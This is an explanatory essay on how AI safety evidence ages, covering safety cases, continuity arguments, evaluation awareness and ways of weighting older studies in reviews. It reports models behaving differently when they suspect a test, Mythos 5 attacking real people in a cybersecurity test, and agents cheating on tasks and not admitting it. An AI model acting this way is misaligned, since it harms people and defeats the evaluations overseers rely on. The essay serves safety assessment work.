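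No check can flag an input that nobody listed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic corrected its February 2026 risk report, which had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic originally rated the risk its models posed in February as "very low" and now rates it as low. The February report was incomplete from the start, but its evidence hadn't gone out of date.

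### The continuous-evolution pattern

Engineers who certify aircraft software can freeze it afterwards, so their evidence stays valid until the next planned change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about AI systems doesn't stay valid in this way. Developers keep retraining models, refreshing their data and giving them new tools, and a company that builds its product on someone else's model may not hear about an update. Some abilities are also discovered only after training, so even a developer with a complete list of changes would not know which safety claims those changes affect.

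For such systems, Lee and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution" pattern, a reusable piece of argument for updating and redeploying a system without writing a new safety case each time. The developer tracks which version each claim and result belongs to, decides what should trigger an update, and produces new claims and evidence as the system changes. Lee and colleagues also link claims to live measurements, an idea from earlier work on "dynamic" safety cases.

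In the hospital, a pharmacist might read 200 real conversations a week in which patients asked about doses. The claim about dosing advice would need another review if the model were replaced or if the sample contained even one piece of such advice. The part of the case about who can read the patients' records could stay unchanged. Live measurement, unlike the check on inputs, can also reveal a change that the supplier never announced.

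But live measurement works well only for large changes in fairly common failures. If the rate of dosing advice jumped to 1%, the pharmacist would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one case in the first week. If it doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance would be 33%. Live measurement is of little use for a failure that must never happen.

Lee and colleagues based their proposals on a review of 112 studies. They kept several older, non-AI studies because the principles of structured argument in them still hold. Methods of arguing for safety seem to go out of date much more slowly than the test results used in those arguments.

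### Results carried over from earlier models

A new model has no history of use, and repeating every test takes time, so developers carry some evidence over from its predecessors. Anthropic does this explicitly by regularly publishing a risk report on all its models, then explaining in each new model's system card whether that model changes the latest report's conclusions.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic wrote in the 1 September system card for Mythos 5.1 that the core argument and the defence of the claims "largely still apply" to the new model. It did not update four of the claims and judged that none of the other four had become much weaker.

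Two of the claims rest partly on Anthropic's own tests of how the model behaves. Anthropic conceded that this evidence was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because the newer model had been used less inside the company. It kept its overall confidence because other evidence also supported each claim.

One of those lines is experience with earlier models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning. Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways to the new ones, so they should all behave similarly. It would probably have noticed if any earlier model had been severely misaligned across many situations, and it noticed no such problem. The new models are therefore unlikely to have this problem either.

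In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called this reasoning a "continuity argument" and relied on it less than before, because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. This discount depends on how much the model has changed, not on how much time has passed.

Anthropic's earlier *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which was mainly about Claude Opus 4, listed what a later model would need to have in common with Opus 4 for the same analysis to apply. Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Conditions written before a release are harder to adjust to get a preferred result than a judgement made when the new model is ready to launch. Anthropic also left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's time in public use, so that the argument would not depend on something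 a new model couldn't have.

Other developers carry over descriptions of their safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the company's approach to safety for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two models before it. Carrying over a description assumes less than carrying over a test result, because a company knows which safeguards it has installed, but it still needs to test whether they work as well on the new model.

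According to the LessWrong post, many of Anthropic's arguments feel "hand-wavy" because they rest on the company not having seen the signs it would expect if something were wrong. How much weight the absence of those signs deserves depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice them. Suppose that one in ten models has a serious hidden problem. If Anthropic would detect such a problem 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 1%. If it would detect the problem only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

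Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on these documents, wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that "the frog continues to boil" in the next model's biology results, meaning that each model does modestly better than the last but none crosses the threshold for stricter safeguards. He doubted that this method would catch a sudden leap in advance, although he thought this model was unlikely to make one. He also tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low.

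A safety case that compares each model only with its predecessor can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If every release raised the risk by 10%, a developer might truthfully call each increase insignificant, yet the risk would almost double after seven releases (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Comparing each model with a fixed earlier one as well would expose the trend. Anthropic does some of this. The September card compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos Preview on one of the main claims, and the risk reports reassess all its models together.

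Even those reports go out of date quickly. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 after that date. Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

### Thirty years of safe flying

A good record can also make people careless. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

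The British government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), examined the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up over nearly four years at a cost of more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

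Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks from the hot duct and from a modification that allowed the aircraft to refuel in the air, and that the loss would then have been avoided. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces this part of his summary. The team finished its safety case about 18 months before the fire.

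Thirty years of safe flying is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a hazard had a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft, the fleet would still have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). The conditions had changed too. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described heavy use of the Nimrods from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and growing maintenance problems as the Ministry repeatedly postponed their retirement. Most of the safe flying therefore came from younger aircraft with a lighter workload. A check for changed inputs would detect a modification to the fuel system but would miss a worn seal, because wear isn't recorded as a new version.

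The flying record was relevant evidence, but the team mistakenly treated it as a reason not to look hard for hazards. Anthropic's continuity argument is also based on a record without disasters. But Anthropic stated the argument openly, gave it less weight when the new model was very different, and also tested the new model. A safety case that did none of these things would be much more like the Nimrod's.

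### When the model suspects a test

Tests of the new model itself avoid the problem of substitution, but some have become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report's assessment of an unreleased model. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models could do.

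New models often suspect they are in a test, which is a more serious difficulty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A safety case depends on the inference that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in real use. That inference fails if the model behaves better because it suspects a test.

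In the hospital example, suppose the chatbot suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 conversations, leaving 120 in which it did not. In the worst case, suspecting a test kept it from giving dosing advice, and it never suspects one with real patients. Only the 120 conversations are then evidence about real use. With no failures in 120 attempts, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit it wanted to prove. If the chatbot behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, all 3,000 conversations count and the original limit stands.

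The hospital can't determine from the 96% figure alone which of these is closer to the truth, because a model may consider that it is being tested and then ignore the possibility. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises one. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results less useful.

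Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's awareness of being tested matters. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means this awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Correcting the test results would require knowing the size and direction of the effect.

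During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the evaluation. A safety case for a newer model could cite the improvement as evidence only if training was the reason.

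Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour of this kind as important evidence, even if the model thought nobody could get hurt. They have a good case, because in July the people were real, and because the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

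When a model suspects it is being tested, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. A failure shows that the model can misbehave, whatever it believed at the time, while a model that passed might have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected a test.

Results from older models are even weaker evidence about the new model than its own results, although the older models recognised tests less often. A clean result for Opus 5 has to carry over from the test to real use, and then from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2. The first step is uncertain even for Opus 5, since awareness of being tested seems to have shaped its choices in 32% of transcripts. Results for Mythos 5.2 need only the first step, although that step is less secure for a model that suspects tests more often.

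Older models have a record of real use, which a new model lacks. Developers can check how well the earlier test results predicted that record. If they predicted it well, developers have some reason to trust the same tests on the successor, as long as the successor doesn't recognise them as tests much more often than the older model did.

Evidence from real use of the new model would give the most direct answer. If the hospital's pharmacist read 3,000 real conversations about doses and found no advice in any of them, the hospital could restore its original limit without knowing what the chatbot suspected. A busy hospital might collect and review that many conversations within months. The acceptable rate for a catastrophic failure might be one in a million. Confirming that rate in the same way would take about three million conversations without a failure, and the developer may well have released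 a successor by then.

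## How can a reviewer decide which older studies to keep?

Claims in a single paper can become outdated at different rates, so a reviewer who accepts or rejects whole papers by age will often misjudge some claims. A safer approach is to sort the claims first, then decide whether to give each old result full weight, give it less weight, retest it or mention it as history.

### Four types of claim

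Iacono sorts claims about generative AI into four types by how much a new model or product is likely to affect them.

| Type of claim | Examples | Expected ageing | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI can't do this" | Fast, after a major release or a change in the test | Date the result, and run a bridge test if the conclusion could change |
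| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, tool use, speed, cost | Fast, when the product, its rules or the means of access change | Record the full configuration and decide which changes would call for a retest |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of failure, effects of prompts | Variable, since a pattern may outlast a score | Retest typical failures and state which mechanism should carry over |
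| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, ways of working | Often slower, but not independent of the model | Keep the model's details and ask whether the effect depends on what it can do |

Research on prompts illustrates why it is hard to predict how quickly findings about error patterns and mechanisms will age. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested three pairs of older and newer models on 218 programming tasks, using five styles of prompt. Structured prompts helped the newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, less than its predecessor and sometimes made its code worse, while Qwen2.5 still gained a lot from worked examples. The claim that these prompting techniques help therefore aged faster for OpenAI's models than for Qwen's.

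Rudyk and colleagues had a good reason for testing old models such as GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when their paper appeared. The tasks came from a collection published in February 2024, and a model trained later might have memorised the answers. A reviewer who filtered studies by model age would penalise this precaution.

Iacono presents his scheme as a proposal and has not validated it. He derived it from an audit that he coded alone, and he wrote the paper in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Sycophancy fits the scheme, because the tendency has persisted in models while its rates have risen and fallen. But a few well-known cases can't show that the four types generally age as expected.

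He also recommends six practices to authors:

1. State which type of claim the paper makes, and so how current the evidence has to be.
2. Publish the "Model Facts", including the exact version, test dates, settings, tools and any model that marked the answers.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If a central claim is important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance for a bridge test.
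5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish any update as a dated addition.
6. Decide what will trigger an update, such as a major successor, and put dates in the wording of results.

A reviewer can do much of this for other people's papers, such as listing the newer models and including dates in sentences, but can't supply settings that the researchers never recorded.

### Checking what a study tested

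Gringras and Salahshoor propose the VERSIO-AI checklist as a reporting standard for authors, but reviewers can also use it as a form for extracting details from old papers. Its 13 items fall into four blocks.

| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of testing |
| Comparison | 4. Choice of a stronger or weaker model, with reasons; 5. Whether the claim is about the frontier, a product in use or one tier of model; 6. What the model was compared with |
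| Settings | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and search; 10. Agent software and number of turns; 11. Prompts |
| Interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that fail item 1, 5 or 7. Most authors could satisfy these items in about two sentences. Their separate specification gives a different rule, based on items 1 and 3, and they admit they haven't reconciled the two. A reviewer worried about a study's age most needs the model version and the test date, because they show which better models were available at the time.

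Rejecting every paper that fails a core item would be too strict for a safety review. A report that an unidentified version of ChatGPT revealed private data is still evidence that such a failure can happen. The checklist also has no item for the model that marked the answers, so a safety reviewer should add one.

### Discounting a study of an older model

Medical reviewers already have a method for giving less weight to studies that don't quite match their question. Under GRADE, a widely used system, they rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to lower the rating for "indirectness", which means that the available studies differ from the question in their patients, treatment, comparison or outcome. Reviewers judge how likely the difference is to change the effect substantially, and the more likely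 it is, the stronger the case for a lower rating.

One of their examples closely resembles replacing an AI model. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then replaced the earlier virus, and the drugs neutralised it much less well in laboratory tests. Nobody had run a trial against the new variant. The guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs, whereas a five-year date limit would have kept those trials at full weight.

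Reviewers can also include older studies and treat them as indirect evidence, instead of excluding them by date. Zeraatkar, Kumbargere Nagraj and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to help people stop taking sleeping pills in *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*. They included trials from any year but expected to treat behavioural trials from before 2000 as indirect evidence.

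In an AI review, the mismatch is usually between the model tested and the model the review asks about. For medical reviews, Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering the rating for most differences between patients, because treatments seldom have very different relative effects in different groups. This default doesn't transfer well to AI, because models differ far more than patient groups do. A sensible default for AI would be to lower the rating of evidence for an old rate unless there is evidence that the rate has stayed stable, and to be more lenient about the direction of a finding when it is the same across several generations of models.

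GRADE doesn't produce a number, and two reviewers may reasonably lower a rating by different amounts. Its main advantage is that the old study stays in the review with a stated reason for the lower rating. Guyatt and colleagues argue that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none.

### Rerunning part of an old study

A bridge test, which runs newer models on an older study's inputs, can replace a guess about indirectness with data. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checked an AI-written account of a real person's life, produced in mid-2025, against the documented record. Because a referee might call that result obsolete, the paper also tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 with the same inputs. Both models' accounts failed the check for every sampled day, and the failure rate was statistically indistinguishable from the original one.

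*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* acknowledges flaws in the comparison. The first account came from ten days of guided conversation, while the new ones came from single requests, and a different person rated the original entries. The test is good evidence that newer models still invent events under these conditions. It can't show whether they have become worse, because the failure rate was already 100%.

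Iacono suggests including important failures, but if a reviewer selects only cases that the old model failed, the new model will tend to look better even if it isn't. For example, if a model fails each of 100 cases half the time at random, it will fail about 50 of them on the first run. If researchers run the same model again on only those 50, it will fail about 25, so its failure rate on these cases appears to have halved. To avoid this, researchers can rerun the old model alongside the new one, or choose cases by their content without looking at the old results.

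Small bridge tests work best for common failures. If a new model never fails in 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Such a test could overturn an old claim that models fail half the time, but it couldn't show that a dangerous failure has disappeared.

### Keeping the review current

Medicine's experience with living systematic reviews is discouraging, though the format would seem ideal for AI. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 of them. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates and only four had received more than one. The study checked 16 of the reviews for missing evidence and found 119 potentially eligible trials that they didn't cover, compared with 118 that they did. The review authors interviewed for the study blamed lost funding, heavy workloads and editorial delays.

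The work can also grow quickly. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) describe their own review of COVID-19 infections without symptoms in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*. Their first search, in March 2020, gave them 89 records to screen, and the one in February 2021 gave them 4,213. They had to recruit 20 volunteers. The workload varies a lot. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of pilot reviews in which authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month.

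A team should therefore decide at the start when it will stop updating its review. Heron and colleagues discuss stopping when the estimates are stable or the question no longer matters, and mention a two-year limit at the medical journal BMJ. Teams should also announce that they have stopped. Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 76 living reviews in which none had a retirement notice, so readers couldn't easily tell an active review from an abandoned one.

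Frequent updates can also make false positives more likely. If a team tests its combined result for significance at each of five equally spaced updates, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Natarajan and colleagues think correcting for this may be important when a result can trigger a formal decision, but is unnecessary when the review only summarises the current evidence.

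The estimate of how often AI models misbehave may never stabilise, because each major release can change it. A team with limited time could continually update only its table of current rates, and update the rest of the review when new research or methods seem likely to change the findings. Stokes and colleagues also favour this test for medical reviews.

### Running the analysis with and without older studies

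A reviewer who is unsure whether old results matter can calculate the answer with and without them. AISI's cheating tests are a convenient example because each model had 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Using only the newest of these models gives an estimate of 12.6%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Using all three gives 12.7%, with a standard error of 0.9. The older results barely change the estimate and make it more precise. (Both standard errors treat the runs as independent. They are probably too small, since many runs share a task.)

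The reviewer should also compare the old results directly with the new one, because an average that includes both will hide part of any difference. The two older models averaged 12.75%. That is 0.15 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so a real change of three points could easily have gone unnoticed. A later model could also break the pattern.

Old and new results may disagree for reasons other than age. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), published in May, found no cheating by Claude Opus 4.5. *BAITBENCH* (2026), published in August, found that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, cheated in 76.1% of cases. The tests were very different, so these results alone don't show that cheating rose sharply between the two models. *BAITBENCH* planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents would take them.

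How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the test. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 20.8% of cases in *BAITBENCH* but never in one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). Comparing results with and without older studies is therefore most informative when the old and new studies used the same test.

### A worked example

Suppose a government department asks in December 2026 for a brief on the question "Do AI agents cheat on assigned tasks, how often, and do human reviewers notice?" Answering it requires three claims. Whether agents cheat is about a mechanism and a tendency, how often they cheat is about current behaviour, and whether human reviewers notice is about people.

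The reviewer finds six studies. The two oldest are Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 flight-simulator experiment and the 2016 account of the boat-racing agent by Clark and Amodei. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested programming agents and found that cheating had fallen over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. The other three are *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and Gray Swan's tracker.

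| Study | Relevant finding | Type of claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | People miss what an automated aid fails to flag | Effect on people | Keep, with a large discount |
| Clark and Amodei, 2016 | A system trained to score points may not do the task | Mechanism | Keep |
| *EvilGenie*, November 2025 | Cheating fell in one developer's models | Current behaviour | Report as history |
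| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | Rates from 0% to 13.9% | Current behaviour | Report as history |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, May 2026 | Models that cheat once almost always do so again | Error pattern | Retest |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Rates from 0.8% to 62.8% | Current behaviour | Keep |

In the brief, Gray Swan's results show that today's agents cheat. Clark and Amodei's older boat example can't show that, but it adds a reason to expect cheating from other systems that developers train to maximise a score.

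The reviewer takes the current rate from Gray Swan, which tested the newest models. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's scenarios cover 11 environments, and it ran each variant five times. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

*EvilGenie* reports a decline in cheating that is useful as history, but its results can't rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is newer, but the models it tested include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so its rates belong in the brief only with the names of the models.

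The finding about repeated cheating comes from 20 long sessions with each of three models, all of which now have successors. A retest could be expensive. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs, as it did in Gray Swan's test, researchers would need about 1,250 runs to expect ten with cheating they could follow up. If the department can't pay for that, the reviewer can report the finding with its date and leave open whether it still holds.

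None of the six studies tested whether people notice when an agent cheats. The flight-simulator experiment is very indirect evidence because the task was different and the aid had failed rather than cheated. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked and described it as wrong less than half the time. This finding is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account, but it isn't evidence about human reviewers.

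The reviewer could then write:

> AI agents sometimes cheat on assigned tasks. In tests published in December 2026, they cheated in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and up to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In May 2026, three earlier models that had cheated once almost always cheated again, but we have not retested this on current models. We found no direct test of whether human reviewers notice the cheating. In a 1999 experiment, people often missed problems that an automated aid had failed to flag, so staff may need independent checks.

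A two-year cut-off would remove the studies from 1999 and 2016. The brief would still report that agents cheat, but the problem might look like a recent fault in a few products. The brief would also have no evidence on whether people notice the cheating, and the reviewer might be tempted to fill the gap with AISI's finding about what models admit. A wider search would reduce this loss, since it could find the 2025 trial in which doctors failed to correct many of the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice, though that trial was about mistakes, not cheating.

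The cut-off would not improve the estimate of how often agents cheat. It would keep the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they appear in a paper from May 2026. A reviewer who treated every remaining study as current would report a range of 0% to 62.8%. The 0% comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which also have successors.

### Can reviewers agree on the types?

Nobody has tested whether different reviewers would assign claims to the same types, and similar exercises suggest that they would often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to sort tasks into 12 classes but merged some because kappa was 0.692, below their minimum of 0.75. Their estimate of the share of abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general would be 50.2% or 58.6%, depending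 on which of two coders they treated as correct.

For each older study, reviewers could begin by asking only whether a new model would probably change the conclusion, because simpler judgements may be more reliable. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, raters agreed poorly on what kind of invention an entry contained, with kappas of 0.387 and 0.573 in two rounds, but their yes-or-no judgement of whether an entry failed the check was much more robust.

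Two reviewers can sort the claims independently and discuss only the disagreements that would change what happens to a study. For example, one might call Gray Swan's cheating rates a ranking and the other might call them product behaviour, but both types of claim go out of date quickly, so both reviewers would want the newest result.

### What if the old model is gone?

Once a model has been retired, it can't be fully compared with a new one. But if the original researchers published their prompts and scoring rules, anyone can still test whether a current model shows the same behaviour. If they also published the old model's answers, a new rater can score both sets of answers together, which removes at least one source of difference.

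Some researchers repeat an older experiment before the models it used are shut down. In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) repeated a study of how well language models find security flaws in programs that run on a blockchain. OpenAI had scheduled the original model versions for shutdown in 2026. They confirmed the original result on GPT-4, which found most of the flaws but also raised many false alarms. The newer Gemma-3 showed the same pattern, while two other models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more flaws.

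If the prompts and the old model are both unavailable, the reviewer should report the result as history. A new test for the same failure may still be worth designing.

### "Mechanism" as an excuse

A reviewer who likes an old result can justify keeping it by calling it a mechanism. The label makes almost any finding look durable, because a reviewer can usually think of a reason why newer models should behave the same way. Guyatt and colleagues warn that reasoning from mechanisms is "less secure" than direct evidence.

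In the work of Iuliano and colleagues, the type of model design was a plausible explanation for the results but was not enough to predict them. GPT-4 and Gemma-3 shared a pattern and a basic design, in which every part of the network processes each piece of text. But two models with another common design, which activates only some parts at a time, behaved quite differently from each other.

Before looking at newer studies, a reviewer can write down the mechanism thought to explain an older result, the conditions it needs and the result that would count against it. For cheating, the mechanism might be that developers reward agents for passing a check that doesn't fully measure the task. If a developer changed that practice and its agents cheated just as often, that would be evidence against the explanation. Even a well-supported mechanism justifies only a claim about the direction of an effect,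 not the continued use of an old percentage. The same standard should apply to reassuring and alarming results.

### When a cut-off date is the better choice

Applying a cut-off date takes much less time than sorting claims. If sorting takes ten minutes per study, two people working independently on 200 studies need about 67 hours in total, while a database filter takes seconds. A cut-off also leaves less room for judgement, so a reviewer can't keep one old study and drop another because of the studies' conclusions.

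This protection works only if the reviewer chooses the date before seeing the studies. In the worked example, a reviewer who chose the date afterwards could pick June 2026 and keep only Gray Swan's results, or pick 2016 and drop only the study about people. A reviewer who sorts claims can reduce the same risk by publishing the rules in advance and listing every excluded study with a reason.

A cut-off is the better choice when no relevant study could be older, as Cochrane's rule requires. It is also reasonable when the question is only about current performance and there are enough studies of current models, though the cut-off should then apply to the model's release date instead of the paper's publication date. It may also be the least bad option when the reviewers have a strong stake in the answer and no independent person can check how they sort the claims.

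A brief can apply a date cut-off to one claim and not to another. In the cheating example, the reviewer could accept only tests of current models as evidence of the cheating rate, but search without a date limit for evidence on whether people notice the cheating.
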